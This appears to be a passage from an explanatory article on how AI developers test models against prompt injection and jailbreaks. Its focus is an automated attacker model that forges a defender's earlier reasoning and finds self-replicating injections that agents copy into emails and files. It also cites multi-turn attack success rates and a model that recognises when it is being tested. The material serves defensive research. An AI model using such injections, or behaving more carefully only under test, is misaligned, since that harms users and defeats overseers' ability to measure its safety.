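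The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks there is also a limit in principle. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) states that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier links to is about jailbreaks and that future designs might separate trusted from untrusted text. If Schneier is right, a flywheel could keep making attacks harder without ever making a model safe from all of them.

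A new model does not necessarily improve on the last. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust what the models refuse. These regressions are not direct evidence about prompt injection. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If it is more careful during tests, attack tests could be less informative.

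### What a developer's own attacker can miss

GPT-Red finds some of the same weaknesses as outsiders. It learned to write text that a defender mistakes for its own earlier reasoning, and researchers outside OpenAI discovered a very similar attack around the same time. This is encouraging because it suggests that automated attackers can find real attack methods before their developers know about them.

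But GPT-Red searches only for what its training rewards, so someone must think of a goal before it can train on it. OpenAI found injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, where other agents may read them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that the company had added self-copying to the attacker's goals. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw these injections spread only in simulations and plans to train future models against them.

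Some forms of attack also received less training. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a conversation and at attacks that use images, according to MIT Technology Review. In tests by the technology company Cisco, attacks on the earlier GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time in a single message and 24.68 per cent over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19 and 11.16 per cent.

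OpenAI still uses human red-teamers, who find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It sometimes has GPT-Red explore variations on those attacks. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that it would help to know where human testing is most needed. GPT-Red's success rate can't show this because it covers only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tries.
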